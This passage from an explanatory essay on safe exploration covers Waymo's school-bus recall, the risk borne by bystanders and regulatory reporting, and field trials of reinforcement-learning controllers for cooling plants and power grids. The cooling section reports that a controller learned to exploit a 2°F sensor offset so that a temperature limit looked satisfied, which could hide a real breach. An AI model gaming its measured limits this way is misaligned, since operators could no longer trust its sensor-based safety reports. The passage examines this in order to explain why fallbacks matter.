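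A simulator could have reproduced this too, but only if its designers had imagined a person trapped under the car and modelled what the sensors would detect. A simulation that ends at the first contact would have stopped before the dragging began. The engineers learned from the crash about a sequence of events they had apparently not planned for, and they could then include it in every later test.

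The problem with school buses was easier to foresee, because American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Nobody was hurt, so none of these cases counted against Waymo in its crash comparisons.

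Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 after reports of its cars not stopping for school buses. Its chief safety officer said that updates completed by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

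Any simulator can include a stopped bus, so this failure should have been the easiest of the three to find in advance. It's hard to tell from outside whether Waymo's tests missed it or used buses that looked and behaved too much alike. Real buses stop on hills, behind other traffic and with children on either side. By the rule of three, 100 successful stops in such varied conditions would show only that the car fails less than 3% of the time, and only if those stops resemble the ones it will meet. The later violations on real roads turned out to be a more informative test of the fix.

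All the same, the violations were discovered before a car had hit a child. Counting near misses can expose a fault early, although it doesn't give a death rate. The number of times safety drivers take over is a particularly poor substitute for that rate, because it also depends on how alert the drivers are and how much they trust the car.

### Risk to people who did not agree to it

Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers bear part of the risk from driverless cars, and they can't opt out without staying off the road. Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber test vehicle in 2018, had no chance to refuse that risk, as a patient can by declining to join a trial or a passenger can by declining to ride.

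Human drivers, including learners who have barely driven, also endanger people who never agreed to it. But a learner's mistakes affect one car, while a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars on the same day. However, bystanders stand to gain from a successful experiment more directly than most trial patients do. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, and if that figure is about right, pedestrians are safer around its cars than around the drivers they replace. That evidence did not exist when the company sent out its first driverless cars, so it can't have justified sending them.

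Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled the effect of selling autonomous cars once they were slightly safer than the average human driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect. They found that the earlier start could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Waymo's comparison gives a smaller but more concrete figure of about 55 serious crashes avoided by June 2026.

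This is a strong argument against waiting for perfection, but it depends on somebody knowing that the cars are safer. The model's early cars are 10% better than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles, and showing a 10% reduction in reported injuries would take about 720 million. A regulator would therefore have to approve such a car largely on other evidence. The argument is much stronger for a car that prevents most injury crashes, because a few million miles can show that it does.

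The public relies on regulators rather than individual consent. No federal agency has to approve a driverless car's software before it goes on the road, though NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls. States set widely differing rules for testing and service. California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and a second agency licenses passenger services. In August 2023, that agency allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand in San Francisco over the objections of city officials. About ten weeks later, the motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

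Permits like these depend on honest reports. An NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, including many too minor for the police to record. Cruise's first reports left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The order covers only crashes, so it did not require Waymo to report driving past a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report, and the Austin count came from the school district.

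## Power and cooling plant: trying new settings in systems that must keep running

A cooling plant usually recovers from a badly chosen fan speed, so outside a simulator, the assumptions behind calculated limits are most likely to hold in equipment like this.

Control engineers also studied exploration early. In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described what he called dual control, in which a controller must both steer a plant and disturb it enough to learn how it responds. He showed that one can in principle calculate the best combination, though doing so is rarely practical. According to *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024), Feldbaum observed that optimal controllers for uncertain systems tend to both regulate and experiment.

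### Why a steady plant reveals so little

Suppose a plant follows the rule

y = b·u + e.

Here u is the change in an input from its usual setting, such as a fan speed, y is the resulting change in an output, such as a temperature, and e is noise. The controller needs an estimate of b. If it holds u at zero, then y = e whatever b is, so even a million readings would give an accurate measure of the noise but no information about b. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) makes the same point about larger systems, where the input's effect "cannot be studied without activation of the input".

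Once the input varies, the usual estimate of b is Σuy / Σu², and its standard error is

σ / √(Σu²),

where σ is the size of the noise. Suppose each extra percentage point of fan speed cools the air by 0.05°C, the noise is 0.3°C, and the engineer wants a standard error of a tenth of the effect, or 0.005°C. Then Σu² has to reach 3,600. Moving the fan up and down by 10 points does this in 36 readings, or three hours at one reading every five minutes. Moving it by 2 points takes 900 readings, or about three days, and longer if the noise drifts slowly instead of varying independently.

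The smaller signal changes the temperature by only 0.1°C, well below the noise in a single reading. So a test signal doesn't have to stand out at any one moment if it runs for long enough. If damage occurs only beyond some temperature, the smaller signal is a much safer way to get the same information.

A plant with several inputs needs more than movement. If two fans always speed up together, the data can show their combined effect but not the effect of either one. Engineers therefore require persistent excitation, which means that in every stretch of N steps the smallest eigenvalue of

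u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + … + u_N u_Nᵀ

stays above some fixed positive number. In other words, the inputs must vary in every direction and keep doing so. This closely resembles the covariate diversity that lets a greedy system learn from varied patients, and ordinary disturbances can sometimes supply it. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that if normal operation already excites the unknown parts of a roughly understood system, a controller can do well without any added test signal.

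A cautious controller can make the problem worse. Suppose the temperature is x degrees from its target, and the controller believes that b has mean m and standard deviation s. To minimise the expected squared error at the next step, it should choose

u = −m·x / (m² + s²).

When m = 1, the controller corrects the whole error if there is no uncertainty, but only a tenth of it if s = 3. In the second case it moves the input very little, so it learns very little about b. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) calls this the "turn-off phenomenon". When the temperature is exactly on target, such a controller does nothing. In the paper's example, a controller that also considers later steps does best with a small push in either direction. Rantzer's controller adds a random term to its commands until it has enough data.

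### Three hours of random settings on a server floor

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested these ideas in a large Google data centre. Dozens of air-handling units cooled the server floor, each with a fan and a water valve. Every 30 seconds, the software changed each control by a small random amount:

new setting = old setting + v, with v drawn uniformly between −Δ and Δ.

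It kept the control within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. The limit Δ protected the hardware from sudden movements.

After three hours of random settings, the researchers fitted a simple linear model to the data and used it to run the floor for about a day. They did the same with two other models, one fitted to a week of ordinary records (56 times as much data) and one fitted to three hours of data from a controller that always treated its current estimates as correct and never experimented. In periods when temperature and pressure were close to target, running costs averaged 110 with the model from random settings, 118 with the model from ordinary records and 140 with the model from the controller that never experimented. The model from random settings also had the lowest costs at every level of server load and water temperature they compared.

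The model trained on the week of records did worse because the old controllers had kept the air temperature at a fixed offset from the temperature of the incoming water. The model could predict the air temperature from the water temperature without learning how the fans and valves affected it. Each model was tested for only one day, but the result matches what the theory predicts.

Lazic and colleagues estimated that their method could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs. They described the exploration as safe but didn't report a count of breaches. They also left open whether the system would need to explore again as equipment and conditions changed.

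### From recommendations to direct control at Google

Google had started more cautiously with the rest of its cooling. From 2016, software recommended settings and people decided whether to use them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind, Google's AI company, announced a 40% cut in the cooling bill. But operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much work, so in 2018 Google let the software control the cooling directly.

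*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google software that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how much energy different actions would use. The software discards actions it has little confidence in, then chooses the most efficient one that meets the operators' safety limits. The local control system checks the action again before carrying it out. Operators can switch the software off at any time, which returns the plant to its old rules. Google also limited the software to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings.

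Over nine months, the improvement in efficiency relative to a historical baseline grew from 12% to about 30%. Some of the improvement may reflect the season, since one operator praised the software for learning to exploit winter weather. Gasparik and colleagues don't report how often the software explored or exceeded a limit. It discarded low-confidence actions, which suggests that it did little deliberate exploration.

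### Live control of two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of exploration in working plant in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted Google's method to the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In each three-month experiment, the reinforcement learning software and the existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers compared the two over hours with similar weather and load.

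The software chose 12 settings every five minutes. In 95% of decisions, it took the action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among its ten neural networks. In the other 5%, or about 14 decisions a day, it explored by counting disagreement in an action's favour and picking at random from the most promising actions.

Every action, exploratory or not, had to meet 59 limits on the settings themselves, which the software could guarantee, and 24 limits on later sensor readings, such as water temperatures, which it could only predict. An action passed a sensor limit if the predicted reading plus one standard deviation of the networks' predictions was within that limit.

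With this thin margin, an action that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time, even if the disagreement measured the error correctly and errors were normally distributed. Luo and colleagues accepted this risk because the building managers could tolerate small breaches and because the team found it impossible to guarantee future readings.

The software saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. It met the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. If the software exceeded a limit by more than the allowed amount, or found no action that met every limit, the old controller took over automatically. A person then had to switch the software back on.

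The old controller's records caused the same problem as at Google. The controller followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed, and a model trained on its data predicted energy use well without using the settings at all. The engineers discovered this by having the model predict what would happen if, for example, one chiller ran instead of two, and checking the prediction against what they knew. They found it better to train only on data from the software's own control, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules.

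*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as evidence from two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout, which seems right. The savings were also smallest in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was close to capacity.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues trained a policy on past records instead of trying random actions, and built known physics into the model. They then ran the policy for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The operator first let it control four of a server room's cooling units, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The cooling energy used per unit of server energy fell by 14% to 21%. Much of the potential saving comes from the fans, whose power rises with the cube of their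 speed, so running one 10% slower cuts its power by 27%.

They observed no breach of the temperature limits in 2,000 hours. By the rule of three, that is still compatible with a rate as high as one breach every 670 hours or so, about 13 a year. That rate might be tolerable if each breach made an aisle slightly warm for a few minutes.

Zhan and colleagues also compared methods on a small test system with 22 servers. Conservative Q-learning, which avoids actions that the data don't support, saved energy but let the air get too warm, so avoiding those actions doesn't guarantee that a system stays within a safety limit.

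They consider it nearly impossible to train a policy by interacting with a real cooling system. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives similar reasons for training in a simulator, including the risk of overheating. The experiments by Lazic and Luo show that this claim is too strong, at least where engineers can restrict the settings to a known range. But widening control from four units to eleven was also a form of exploration, and the data centre's operator decided when to take the next step.

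Houses are cheaper places to test new controllers. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found that a learning controller saved 20.9% of heat-pump energy (95% interval 2.6% to 38.3%) compared with a constant temperature setting. A conventional predictive controller saved nearly as much. The learning controller needed less engineering work, but starting it safely was one of the main difficulties.

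The vendor Phaidra (2026) announced that its learning agent had reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers in live tests on liquid-cooled AI computers. The cloud company CoreWeave plans to extend the agent across its liquid-cooled fleet. The announcement gives no exploration rate or count of breaches, and nobody independent appears to have checked the figures.

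Such deployments are still unusual. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies had applied their controller in a real building. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

### Why cooling plant forgives wrong assumptions

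Several assumptions behind calculated limits failed during these experiments, including one that most methods make, that the plant will respond tomorrow as it does today. In Luo and colleagues' buildings, dirt gradually reduced the chillers' efficiency until a cleaning suddenly restored it. Temperature readings drifted, then jumped when somebody recalibrated the sensors. Engineers also made several changes to the program that carried out the software's commands.

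Sensor errors can hide a breach of a temperature limit. At one point, the sensor in a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45°F. The software learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which made the pipe sensor read exactly 45°F. This saved energy and stayed within the limit. But if the pipe sensor had been the faulty one, reading 2°F too low, the water would have been at 47°F and the data would have shown no breach.

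These errors did little harm mainly because there was time to correct them. Let M be the distance to the danger point and r the fastest rate at which the plant could approach it. Exploration leaves a way back if

M / r > time to notice + time for the fallback to work.

If a room is 2°C below its temperature limit and can warm by at most 0.2°C a minute, it will take at least ten minutes to reach the limit. If the software detects the rise within five minutes and the old controller stops it within another three, the room stays safe, even if the model was completely wrong about the action. If the room can warm by 1°C a minute, it could reach the limit in two minutes, and the same fallback would be too slow.

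Some actions in a cooling plant do not meet this condition. The chillers in Luo and colleagues' experiment could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a wrong decision to stop one could not be quickly reversed. The engineers used fixed rules for that decision and let the learned model control the settings that could be changed more quickly.

Data centres built for AI may also have less time to react. Phaidra describes clusters that go from idle to full power within seconds, while conventional liquid-cooling controls take three to five minutes to respond. Operators compensate by over-cooling, which increases M but wastes energy. A learning controller that saves energy by removing this extra cooling also has less time to correct its own mistakes.

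### The power grid has seconds

On 28 April 2025, the electricity system of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute of the first large losses of generation. No operator could have noticed a bad experiment and reversed it in that time. Automatic protection can also make a failure worse, because equipment that disconnects to protect itself leaves the rest of the grid with more load.

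Grid operators plan for the loss of any one component, a rule known as N-1. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and each is carrying 60. Every sensor reading is normal, but if one line fails, the other has to carry 120. Under N-1, the operator must already treat this state as unsafe. A learning controller would have to check each action against every possible single failure, most of which may never have happened on that grid.

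Growing a safe set in small steps also works poorly for switching power lines. A pump can run slightly faster than before, but a line is either connected or not, so there is no intermediate setting to test first. Switching a line immediately moves power onto other lines.

Researchers have mostly worked on this in simulation, in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The agents had to keep electricity flowing by rearranging the connections between lines. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the 2019 network had 20 lines and 5 generators, and the larger 2020 network had 59 lines and 22 generators. The 2019 winners trained a neural network that began by imitating existing decisions. The results were encouraging, but an agent that caused a blackout in training could start again. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning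 for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) describes the field as still at its very beginning and notes that entrants partly tailored their methods to particular competitions. More recently, *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts ideas from the game-playing program AlphaZero for such controllers.

None of the competition agents acted on a live grid. Diao and colleagues (2020) connected a learning agent to the control centre of the grid in Jiangsu, China, but the tests they reported used snapshots of the grid's state. It is unclear from published work whether any learning controller now switches transmission lines without an operator's approval, and there is no good public evidence that one explores by doing so.

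The grid also needs less exploration than a cooling plant. The equations for power flow are well established, so operators can calculate much of what opening a line will do before they open it. They know less about how thousands of generators and their controls will react to a sudden disturbance. Engineers in western North America have tested this by connecting a 1,400-megawatt braking resistor for half a second and recording how the grid's oscillations die away. The test disturbs a live grid, but the engineers plan it in advance and fix its size and duration.

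### Which limits deserve trust

A fixed range on a setting is the most dependable limit in these deployments, but it is only as good as the knowledge used to set it. Lazic and colleagues took their ranges from past operation. Luo and colleagues worked theirs out with the building managers, who had never had to specify such limits so precisely. A range based on a mild season may not be safe in a heatwave.

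Limits on predicted temperatures are less trustworthy, and formal guarantees remain unproven in working plant. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) certified a heating and cooling policy with a margin of about 2°C, using the same kind of smoothness constant as the safe-set methods. The certificate applies to a simulated house, where nobody has to estimate the effects of dirt or sensor drift. It also covers only one of the study's two policies, and the headline energy saving of 27.6% came from the other.

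The cooling experiments therefore support relying on fallbacks more than relying on calculated probabilities. Luo and colleagues' margin of one standard deviation worked because a breach did little harm and the old controller could take over. Using the same margin on a transmission line would be reckless, and a wider one would still depend on the model's error estimates.
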